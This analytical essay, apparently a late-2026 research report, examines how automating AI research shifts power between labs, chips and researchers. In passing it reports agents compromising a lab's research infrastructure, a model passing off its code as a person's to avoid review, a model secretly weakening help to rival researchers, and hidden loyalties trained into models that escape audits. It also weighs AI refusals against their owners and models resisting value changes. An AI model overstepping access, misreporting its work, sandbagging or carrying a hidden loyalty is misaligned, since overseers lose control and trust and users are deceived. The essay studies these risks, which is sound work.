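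Once someone has set up an experiment, AI is often better than people at running and refining it. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original program was, and real training runs have far less inefficiency to remove.

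Interpreting results is harder to test. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, for example while investigating why a model scored badly. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's in 64% of cases. The figure for Opus 4.5, five months earlier, was 51%. But the person had gone wrong in all of these cases. In another 127, where the person's next step had been good, the AI's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. An AI with that record could give a useful second opinion, but a lab that always let it overrule its researchers would lose many of their good decisions.

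Agents do much of the monitoring and repair of large training runs. They succeeded in 79% of OpenAI's monitoring tasks. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two or three days. People still decide whether to scale a run up, pause it or release the model.

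They also have to decide how much access an agent should have. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of the training system, paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and resumed work under tighter restrictions. A lab may therefore need people for work that its AI can do but cannot yet be trusted to do unsupervised.

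### Can AI choose the right experiments?

Research taste may decide how much leverage the best researchers keep. The most direct test of it is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which set eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent carried them out, so coding skill could not decide the result. *TasteVal* compared Claude on each task with the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently, and that efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

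A lab that got the same advantage on all its experiments would learn as much as if it had 2.3 times as many chips. This skill was supposed to keep top researchers valuable when compute is scarce, so the result weakens their position more than any count of AI-written code does. But it covers only eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn chose. Deciding which questions a lab should spend a year on is a different problem, and finding out whether the decision was right takes much longer. The recruited experts may also be less skilled than the few people labs compete for with nine-figure offers.

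Longer projects are difficult to test. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported METR's evaluations of public models and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had already found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. A researcher's project can last for months, so these tests are much too short to show whether AI can replace human researchers.

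OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Why faster work does not all become faster progress

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that self-improvement weakens in practice, and the labs' experience partly supports him. Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck, and its staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time. Even Cotra, who thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, estimates that a tenfold gain in labour would only double progress.

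METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This seriously challenges Lambert's view, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take the finding largely on trust. It also covers only a year, and companies often discover a bottleneck when it starts to slow them down. Forecasters have also underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

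Specialists disagreed about this before any of these measurements existed, as Toner and colleagues recorded in their report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The evidence since then is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is just another software tool, at least for coding and running experiments. It does not show that full automation is coming, because a lab could automate nine-tenths of its work and still depend on people for the rest.

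The implications of Lambert's objection for staff depend on why gains disappear. People who review code and choose between ideas become more important if gains disappear because they cannot do that work fast enough, but researchers become easier to do without if the cause is a shortage of chips, as described in the last section.

### Fewer researchers, or faster ones?

There is no good public evidence that any frontier developer had cut its research staff by late 2026 because AI could do the work. Most of the available figures suggest that research staffs were growing. Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it went public in November, and by 宁's count its research staff had grown by about 150%. Cotra's calculation assumes that the human workforce is growing about as fast as it did before AI sped up research. The blogger dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor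 of 1.5 to 2 each year. The two Anthropic researchers who credited hiring with much of the acceleration evidently thought that new colleagues still made a difference.

Meta is a partial exception, since it lost slightly more research scientists in a year than it hired. But it was also offering some of the highest pay in the industry, which a company would have little reason to do if it no longer needed researchers, so these losses are better evidence of competition for staff than of automation.

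However, headcount can hide replacement, because a lab that doubles its staff might have tripled it without AI. AI can also take over part of a job without anyone losing that job. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions and spent the time on other improvements.

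A better test would be what happens when people leave. If a lab lost a research team and its AI agents kept the project on schedule, that would be strong evidence of replacement, even if the lab was hiring. Labs could check this because they have records of which projects lost people, how much more AI the remaining staff used, and whether the results came later than planned.

The closest published figures are OpenAI's success rates for tasks that agents complete without human help. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so AI's share of all research work is probably smaller. In Fourie's model of research teams, demand for people typically peaks when AI can do about 91% of their tasks, so a lab at OpenAI's October level would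 still have good reason to hire.

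## Which developers would gain if talent mattered less?

If AI could do researchers' work, some advantage would shift from developers with the best staff to those with the most chips. But chips can substitute for researchers only if the developer also has a model good enough to do research. A company with many chips but a mediocre model might gain little, or even fall further behind.

### An example with two labs

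This example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a lab's research output is

output = labour^0.4 × compute^0.6

Suppose talent-rich Lab A has 1,000 researchers and 1 unit of compute, and compute-rich Lab B has 300 researchers and 2 units. Without AI, A's output is 1,000^0.4 × 1^0.6, or about 15.8, and B's is 300^0.4 × 2^0.6, or about 14.8, so A leads by about 7%. The table shows the results of adding AI in several ways.

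| Case | A's research labour | B's research labour | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People only | 1,000 | 300 | A leads by 7% |
| AI makes each researcher ten times as productive | 10,000 | 3,000 | A leads by 7% |
| AI adds 10,000 researchers per unit of compute at both labs | 11,000 | 20,300 | B leads by 94% |
| The same, but B's model needs ten times the compute per researcher-equivalent | 11,000 | 2,300 | B's output is 81% of A's |

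If AI only multiplies what each person does, A keeps its 7% lead whatever the multiple. If AI can work as an extra researcher, B overtakes A because it has twice the chips and can run twice as many copies. But if B's model needs ten times as much compute as A's to do one researcher's work, B gets only 2,000 AI researchers to A's 10,000.

Once AI researchers greatly outnumber people, output is roughly

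*a*^0.4 × *C*

where *a* is the number of AI researchers that a lab gets from one unit of compute, and *C* is its compute. Doubling *C* doubles the output, while cutting *a* to a tenth divides it by about 2.5. B can therefore match A as long as its model needs no more than about 5.6 times as much compute per researcher-equivalent. If labour had an exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the limit would be only about 3. Compute replaces talent only for a developer with access to a capable enough model.

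### How far behind can B's model be?

A lag in months can be converted very roughly into a lag in research labour. Anthropic's scores on its internal capability index have been rising by about 29 points a year, by dprkay's estimate. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that each additional point on the public version of the index yields 16% to 35% more researcher-equivalents from the same compute. The next table assumes that a point is worth the same on both indexes and that Lab A improves at Anthropic's pace.

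| Lag of B's model | Compute B needs per researcher-equivalent, relative to A | B's output, relative to A's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The same | 194% |
| 3 months | 3 to 9 times | 85% to 127% |
| 6 months | 9 to 75 times | 46% to 85% |
| 12 months | 75 times or more | 36% to 46% |

If B's AI lags by a year, it adds no more labour than B's 300 people do, even though B has twice as many chips as A.

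These penalties may be much too large. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running a language model doubles about every six months. At that rate, a model six months behind would need only twice the compute, and B would still lead by 48%. But the estimate leaves out new abilities, which Forethought thinks may have contributed even more to AI's progress, so a factor of two is probably too low.

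Real gaps between developers are in the range where this uncertainty matters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months. An American follower with twice the leader's compute could therefore end up ahead or behind. A developer that relied on a model 6–12 months old would probably end up behind, unless it had far more than twice the compute.

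### Building a model

A developer that builds its own model can use it without a competitor's permission, but to build it, the developer first needs the scarce researchers it hopes the model will replace. This may be one reason for Meta's very large pay offers. A company with plenty of chips could rationally pay a great deal for a small team for two or three years if that team could produce a model that made later hiring less important.

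Spending more cannot remove all of the delay in catching up. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, and the leading developer keeps advancing during that time.

In mid-2026, even the leading developers had no model that could replace their researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, judged that Mythos 5 did not seem close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. In one of the card's examples, the model tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. But Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

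### Buying access from a competitor

Buying access is fast and fairly cheap. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and customers can also get it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Chan and colleagues treat 500,000 tokens as roughly a working day's output. That much output would cost $20, plus the charge for input. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for machine-learning research, in which it measures something, tries a change and checks the result.

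A buyer needs its own chips for the experiments but not for this labour. If B could use A's model without restrictions, it would be in the third row of the first table. But it would be paying its main competitor, which could spend the money on more chips.

The seller of a model also sets the conditions for using it. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. By default, Anthropic also keeps data from Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, so it would be storing a competitor's research questions.

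Governments can also interrupt access. Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* records that a US export control on the two models took effect on 12 June 2026 and that the Commerce Department ended it on 30 June. Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately set the model's safety filters much more cautiously than at any earlier launch, so that they blocked many requests that were probably harmless. A lab that had moved most of its research to Fable 5 would have lost over two weeks of work or had to do it with a weaker model.

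### Using an open-weight model

A developer can run an open-weight model on its own chips, where nobody else can withdraw the model, see what the developer is working on or stop the model from answering questions about training. The developer can also train the model further on its own research records, which might make up for some of the model's weaknesses.

The main limit is that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by some months. Many of the strongest are Chinese, so Amodei's 6–12 months is a reasonable guide to the gap, and on the less optimistic estimates that is too far behind for B. Every other follower can download the same model, so it would help B more against labs with fewer chips than against A. Developers may also stop publishing their best work once a model can do valuable AI research.

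### Copying and theft

A cheaper way to approach a leader's abilities is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The new model learns only from what those answers reveal, and the developer training it has to collect many of them without the seller noticing. Fable 5 has filters to detect such attempts. A leader could also prevent distillation by not selling access to its model.

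Someone who stole a model's parameters would have the whole model, without its safeguards. Anthropic thinks a determined, highly sophisticated state attacker would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the parameters. An attacker who stole them would also get the model's research abilities. Amodei says Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better secure its parameters.

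A developer that stole the leader's model would still need enough chips to run it, and the model would start to become outdated immediately. To keep up with the leader, the developer would have to steal again or use the stolen model to make discoveries faster than the leader does.

Developers also learn from each other when researchers change jobs and take much of the "recipe" for a frontier model with them. Replacing people with AI could close this route. A lab with a few dozen human researchers would have fewer people who could leave with its methods, and rivals could not hire away its AI researchers. Trailing developers that now rely on hiring the leader's staff might therefore find it harder to catch up.

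### Anthropic's limits on rival research

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 shows how a leading lab can sell a model while trying to keep competitors from using it for research. Fable 5 was the first model in the powerful Mythos class that the general public could use. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Fable would deliberately weaken its answers to requests for help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures.

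Willison (2026) reproduces the original text, which gives pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design as examples. Anthropic planned to weaken Fable's answers by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or lightly adjusting its parameters. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The restriction would therefore have cost Anthropic little revenue, but those organisations could include its most serious competitors.

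Secretly weakened help could harm a competitor more than a refusal would. A lab can respond to a refusal by switching to another model, but it may act on subtly bad advice and run a large experiment that fails, which can cost millions of dollars in compute.

Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Many researchers were unconvinced. Nathan Lambert called the company "anti-science". Dean Ball thought the policy made it much more plausible that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities in a few hands slows science.

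Small companies were also worried. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, points out that ordinary software firms now train their own models. Ready's travel start-up, for example, has a model that ranks search results. Such a company can't be sure whether the limit applies to it, and if Fable gave it a bad answer about its model, it would not know whether the limit was the reason.

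Anthropic apologised within about a day and said it would make the limit visible. Under the revised policy, a request that triggers the filter in Anthropic's apps goes to the weaker Claude Opus, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2, released in November, mentions safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but not for AI development.

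Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group fast.ai, had a more basic objection. He argued that if Anthropic wants to slow recursive self-improvement, the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier research while everyone else keeps access. The frontier would then stand still "by definition", and no lab would gain a dangerous amount of power. Anthropic had instead used its top model itself and restricted others' use of it. Howard does not want to slow AI down, and proposed the rule to test whether Anthropic's policy matched its stated aims.

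Howard is right that the restriction widens Anthropic's lead if it works. But under his alternative, the other labs would use the best model to catch up, and sooner or later one of them would produce a better one. The frontier would still advance, and the rule would then apply to the new leader. Howard's rule would also give developers a powerful research tool regardless of their safety practices, which is what Anthropic said it feared. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic has fully legitimate reasons not to want others to use these models for frontier development.

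Concern about safety and concern about competition would both lead to this restriction, so the restriction alone is not evidence of which mattered more to Anthropic. The same is true of its decision to redact much of METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. A better test is whether the company accepts limits on its own research. In November, Amodei proposed legal speed limits on all developers, including Anthropic, to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

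### Will labs keep their best research models?

A leading developer could prevent rivals from using its model by keeping it internal. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen of them expected AI companies or governments increasingly to reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer about whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Half of these expected companies to keep the models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on things like government intervention or the company's culture.

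The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a company would not want to help its competitors. Limited compute came up in ten interviews. One former frontier-lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that were true, selling access would be the better use of a lab's chips only if it brought in more than ten times their cost. The danger of others copying the model or using it irresponsibly came up in six interviews.

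In ten interviews, however, participants mentioned labs' need for money as a reason against secrecy. A start-up founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and investors want growing revenue. Participants in seven interviews mentioned government intervention, and one frontier-lab researcher expected the FBI to raid a company that kept such a model secret. Some participants expected a compromise in which a lab keeps a very capable model to itself and sells smaller models distilled from it.

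The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in the subject. Events since then support parts of both predictions. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, about three months before the public got a model of that class. In the table of lags, a three-month advantage corresponds to a factor of 3 to 9 in compute per researcher-equivalent. But Anthropic did release Fable 5, and in November it put Fable 5.2 on general sale at a lower price than its predecessor. Revenue seems to have mattered more than secrecy so far, though no model on sale could yet do a researcher's whole job.

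### Who stood to gain in late 2026?

Google looks the best placed of the large technology companies. It planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, about four times OpenAI's commitment to compute. The two sums are not directly comparable, since Google's spending also covers search and cloud customers and buys equipment that lasts for years. But even a modest share of it would buy a great deal of research compute.

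Google also has a model close to the frontier. In Anthropic's own comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, against 49.1% for Fable 5.2. Gemini beat Fable by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Google therefore resembles Lab B, but with little lag. It lost several of its best-known researchers in 2026, and automating research would make such losses less damaging.

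A company with a similar budget but a weaker model would be in a more awkward position, because its chips may be worth more to the leader than to itself. If B's model needs ten times the compute, a unit of compute produces about 2.5 times as much research at A as at B. B could earn more by renting its chips to A than by using them for its own research, but each chip it rented out would increase A's lead. According to a comment in the forum discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sold a large part of its compute to Anthropic while it was losing senior staff. This is weak evidence about xAI's reasons, but it is the kind of deal the example predicts.

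Specialist labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit less from their ability to attract researchers, and they have less money of their own than the technology giants. They do have good models, and they get early access to the models they build. Their talent would still be an advantage if it produced a lead large enough to last after talent stopped mattering.

Start-ups founded by star researchers, such as the one Jeff Dean left Google to create, have far fewer other advantages. For example, a start-up with 100 excellent researchers and 0.05 units of compute produces 6.6% of Lab A's output before automation. When both have equally good AI researchers, this falls to 5.2%, close to its share of compute, although its own output has doubled. The example assumes that AI matches the founders' judgement. If the founders remained better than AI at choosing experiments, buying access to AI researchers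 could benefit them greatly by supplying the hundreds of assistants they could not afford to hire, provided the leading labs would sell it to them for that purpose.

Chips are the main constraint for Chinese developers. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so even while the two countries cooperate on safety. Suppose a Chinese lab has 1,000 researchers, like Lab A, but only 0.3 units of compute. Its output would be 49% of Lab A's before automation and, if its AI is as good as Lab A's, 32% afterwards. If its model also needs ten times the compute per researcher-equivalent, its output after automation would be 21% of Lab A's.

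Automating research would therefore make chip controls more powerful. They now limit a Chinese lab's experiments, and they would also limit how many automated researchers it could run. China's large supply of trained researchers would do less to offset these limits. Chinese developers could still use distillation and open-weight models to follow the leaders, and more efficient algorithms would reduce the number of chips they need. They may also have different goals from the leaders. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that AI companies in China mostly want to build applications and make money.

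### Would the leader pull away?

Forethought gives the strongest argument that automation would entrench the leading developer. If a developer fully automated AI research and its AI researchers improved their successors quickly enough, its models might become dramatically better within months, even without new chips. A six-month lead would then mean a much larger gap in ability than it does today. One former frontier-lab researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues feared that the first company to reach this point could gain permanent control over how AI develops.

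This could happen without an intelligence explosion, because a faster pace alone means each month of delay leaves a developer further behind. A six-month lag meant a gap of 7 or 8 index points at Anthropic's older pace of about 15 points a year, compared with 14 or 15 points at a pace of 29 a year.

A rich follower may gain because research gets harder at the front. The leader has to find each improvement for the first time, while a follower can learn from a published paper, a product or a former employee that something works, and then use its compute to reproduce it. If AI labour is cheap, this takes little time. Chan and colleagues also expect the spread of technology to help limit any one actor's power. And as long as labs need revenue, they have to sell models good enough to be useful to a follower's engineers.

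The two-lab example suggests when each argument applies. Suppose each lab's model improves in proportion to the lab's research output, and both labs face equally hard problems. If B's model needs more than 5.6 times as much compute as A's to do one researcher's work when automation arrives, A does more research and its lead grows. Below that limit, B does more research and catches up. The limit is roughly the ratio of B's compute to A's, raised to the power of 2.5, so it rises to about 16 if B has three times A's compute and falls to about 2.8 if B has one and a half times as much. The limit would be higher if B could imitate A, though restrictions on the use of A's models would make imitation harder.

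A talented lab with few chips therefore has a strong incentive to extend its lead before automation is complete, and a rich follower has a strong incentive to narrow the gap by then, even at enormous cost. A pause also sets a developer back more at that stage. On the assumptions behind the table of lags, releasing a model six weeks late reduces its developer's research labour per chip by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.7 during those weeks. A leader far above the limit could absorb that loss, but one only just above it could fall below.

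## Could a developer go ahead without researchers who object?

A developer's managers might want to do something that many AI researchers would refuse to help with. For example, they might release models without testing them for dangerous abilities, or build in a hidden loyalty by training a model to secretly favour its owner's interests while it seems to serve everyone alike. This scenario does not describe any real company.

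A developer needs much less help from researchers to skip tests than to give a model a hidden loyalty. Managers can cancel tests themselves, so they only need researchers to keep building the model and stay quiet. For a hidden loyalty, someone has to prepare the training data, run the training, check that it succeeded and keep colleagues from noticing. AI could help a developer do either by making a walkout less damaging, and for a hidden loyalty it could also do the work that researchers object to.

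### How each kind of staff influence would change

A lab that hires fewer researchers gives fewer candidates a chance to turn it down. According to Amodei, companies take an interest in a rival's responsible practice once a few candidates say it decided where they chose to work. That pressure could continue even if hiring fell sharply, as long as those few candidates were hard to replace. Amodei adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, which automating research would not remove.

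If a developer needed fewer researchers, the extra pay it must offer because of a bad reputation would fall faster than its headcount. Suppose the most willing researcher wants an extra $1,000 a year to work there, the next most willing wants $2,000, and so on. Suppose also that the developer has to pay everyone what its most reluctant recruit demands. Hiring 1,000 people then costs an extra $1 billion a year. Hiring 20 costs an extra $400,000, because the developer needs fewer people and can choose the ones who mind least. Those 20 could probably bargain for much more once they realised how much depended on them, but even $10 million each would total only $200 million.

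Researchers who object can threaten to leave, but the threat weakens as AI becomes able to do more of their work. In the earlier example, a lab that lost half its 1,000 researchers lost between 2% and 50% of its research labour, depending on how many tasks still needed people. If twenty people chose the experiments and AI could do everything else, a walkout by the other 980 would do the developer little harm.

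**Refusing particular work.** When a team refuses a project today, its manager has to ask another team or an outside supplier, so more people learn about it. AI could take over the project without anyone else finding out. Secret go-slows, like the research strikes DeepMind's staff have considered, would also be harder to hide, because a manager could give AI agents the same problem and compare the results.

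**Telling outsiders.** Suppose *n* people know about a project, and each has a probability *p* of telling an outsider, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| People who know | Chance that each one tells | Chance that at least one tells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

A developer that needs only ten people can pick the ten it trusts most, which is why the last row uses a lower probability. Real employees also influence each other, so one resignation may encourage more. In a group of ten, each person knows more about the project but is easier to identify if she talks to outsiders.

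Employees can report only what they understand. In comments that Anthropic published in June 2026, one employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another said that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, but now ask Claude because it is faster. The employee called each of these requests "a lost bid for human collaboration". Two comments don't show how common these experiences are, but people who rarely need each other's help are probably less likely to notice a problem together or organise a protest about it.

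Nobody has measured how many willing people the developer would need. If AI could do all the research except choosing its direction, a few dozen might be enough. If AI could also choose the direction, the developer might need only the executives who give instructions and a few administrators who control access to the model and the chips. It would still need technicians to run the data centres, but they wouldn't have to know what the chips are computing.

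### How ordinary cost-cutting could concentrate control

A company could end up with very few informed employees without intending to silence anyone. Once AI researchers cost less than human ones, a lab might stop replacing staff who leave, or it might keep its staff but gradually give the important work to AI, because waiting for people to read and discuss results slows a project down. A manager who wanted to keep more people involved, out of loyalty or caution, would have to explain to shareholders why the company was spending more and falling behind its competitors. Senior research directors, executives and any government officials who worked closely with the company would probably stay involved longest.

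This concentration of influence could matter more than any acceleration of AI progress. Researchers connect a lab to the rest of the world through friends at other labs, in universities and in the press. Lawyers and sales staff do the same to a lesser extent. If a company also automated its record-keeping, incident reports and public statements, its board, auditors and regulators would depend on information from systems that its leaders controlled. Even without lying, the leaders could mislead people through a habit of presenting everything in the best light.

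Staff correct honest mistakes as well as misconduct. Suppose a chief executive becomes convinced of a bad plan for controlling a very powerful model. In a lab with 1,000 researchers, somebody will probably point out the flaw, and if enough colleagues agree, the chief executive has to listen. A few loyal deputies might not speak up, and AI assistants that flatter their users could make the chief executive more confident. Large teams can also be wrong together, but the worse an idea is, the more likely someone in a large team will object.

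A large staff would also make it harder to give a model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. Dozens or even hundreds of people may know enough about a major release to question what goes into it, and several people usually see even a small change. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that hidden loyalties in small models mostly escaped black-box audits, while checks of the training data found them. Usually only employees can see that data, so a lab that replaced them would lose the people best placed to discover a hidden loyalty.

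A lab with few people is also easier to seize. Anyone who took over a frontier developer today would need most of its researchers to keep working, and they could walk out. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how effective a threat to quit can be. If AI did the research, whoever controlled the data centres, the model's parameters and a few administrator accounts would have most of what made the company valuable. Five people are also easier to bribe or threaten than a thousand. Whoever seized the lab might be a government, an ambitious investor or one of the company's own executives.

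Leaders who replaced their researchers would therefore lose some of their own protection, so a prudent chief executive might keep more researchers than the work required. But companies would have to pay salaries now for protection that would matter only later, so competition might still push them to cut too many researchers.

The argument depends on labs eventually needing fewer people. Automation could first raise demand for researchers, as in Fourie's model, and during that period more people might see what a lab was doing.

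### AI and the need for human cooperation

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought made a related argument about governments in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups. Anyone trying to seize a country illegally has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a small group could go ahead without them. Davidson and colleagues see AI systems' secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions as one of the main risk factors.

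In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei applies the same reasoning to dictatorships. He writes that they need people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". A dictatorship that relied on AI would not face those limits. He also worries about democracies, because AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round the safeguards against turning its army or intelligence services on its own citizens. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

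Amodei also counts AI companies among the dangers, although he leads one. They have large data centres, the best models and the most expertise in using them, and some could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. He thinks they mostly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious. He ranks them as a lesser danger than the Chinese Communist Party, democracies competitive in AI, and other undemocratic countries with large data centres. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz calls that ranking "curious". He also thinks the main effect would be to undermine democracy rather than to favour dictatorship, since democracies work partly because states need many people's cooperation.

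Replacing researchers is much easier than staging a coup, because a chief executive already has the legal right to decide who works on what and can give a project to AI without breaking any law. The two are linked if many people use the developer's model. A model that helps run a civil service or plan military operations, but is secretly loyal to its owner, could give that owner power that no voter had agreed to. A developer might be able to build such a model with very few people, although customers would still have to trust it.

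### Could it find willing people without AI?

Employers often already go ahead over their employees' objections. Google and OpenAI signed military agreements in 2026 despite letters from employees, and when Google gave up Project Maven, another company took the contract. A developer that wants to do something controversial may hire people who approve of it, in which case automation would add little to its ability to go ahead.

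This objection is convincing where researchers disagree. Many support military work, and some probably think current safety tests are a waste of time. A developer could skip those tests today and still keep enough staff to build its next model.

This argument is less convincing for work that nearly everyone rejects, especially if the developer has to keep it secret. Suppose one researcher in twenty would agree to build a hidden loyalty into a model. To find 20 of them, the developer would have to ask about 400 people, leaving 380 who refused but knew about the plan. If each of the 380 had a 1% chance of telling an outsider, the probability of a leak would be about 98%. If AI did most of the work and the developer needed only two people, it would have to ask about 40. About 38 would refuse, and the probability that one of them leaked the plan would be about 32%. A careful recruiter could lower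 the risk in both cases by sounding people out without revealing the plan, but automation would still make the search much safer for the developer.

The developer also needs a model that can replace its researchers, and it needs their help to build one, which they might refuse. The developer could instead buy, copy or steal a model, with the difficulties described in the last section. Needing researchers' help is an obstacle for a company they already distrust, but less so for a company that changes later. Researchers might join a lab because of its safety policies and build the model, and new managers might then drop those policies once the model can do the researchers' jobs.

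Economists would call this a commitment problem. A company has a lot to lose by breaking a promise to researchers it needs, but may lose almost nothing once it no longer needs them. The promises DeepMind's founders obtained from Google in 2014 did not last even though Google still needed researchers. Staff at today's labs therefore have a reason to secure binding commitments while they are still hard to replace.

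### Would the AI refuse?

AI systems that replace human researchers might also refuse to do some work. Anthropic has written a document it calls a constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage on how Claude should refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, or an employee refusing to break antitrust law.

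A refusal by AI could be more disruptive than a strike by human researchers. Researchers rarely all agree, so some usually keep working, but copies of the same model tend to respond alike. A developer whose model refused a project might lose its whole AI workforce for that project at once.

The same similarity makes the refusal easy to overcome. Managers would have to persuade, pay or replace 1,000 human researchers one by one, but they might need to retrain a model only once to stop 1,000 copies of it from objecting. The model's owner controls that training. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and could rewrite it. Another developer might never train its models to refuse such requests.

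A developer might not even have to retrain the model. An AI agent usually sees only what its user shows it, so it may not recognise the purpose of a small piece of a larger project. It also can't reliably check a manager's claim to have the board's approval. And much of what researchers object to, such as releasing a model a month before the safety team has finished testing it, would look more like an ordinary business decision than an illegitimate concentration of power.

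AI refusals could still be useful. Training a model to stop refusing takes deliberate effort and usually leaves records that a board or court might later find. A refusal could stop or at least delay the work if an executive acted on impulse or an intruder got into an employee's account. It would be a much weaker obstacle to a patient owner with a few willing engineers.

Governments can also pressure the owner. If Anthropic's managers had given in to the US Department of War over domestic surveillance, they could have retrained Claude to comply.

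A developer could try to make refusals permanent by training a model to resist any later change to its values. This would protect the public from a bad owner, but it would be dangerous if the model's values were wrong, because nobody could correct them. When Claude disagrees with Anthropic, the company expects it to go no further than conscientious objection, so Claude may decline to take part but should not sabotage the work. It is much less clear what Claude should do if someone without legitimate authority took control of it. As long as developers can't verify a model's values, they have good reason to keep the power to retrain it, but a bad owner could use that power to remove the model's objections.

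### Could the developer control what it built?

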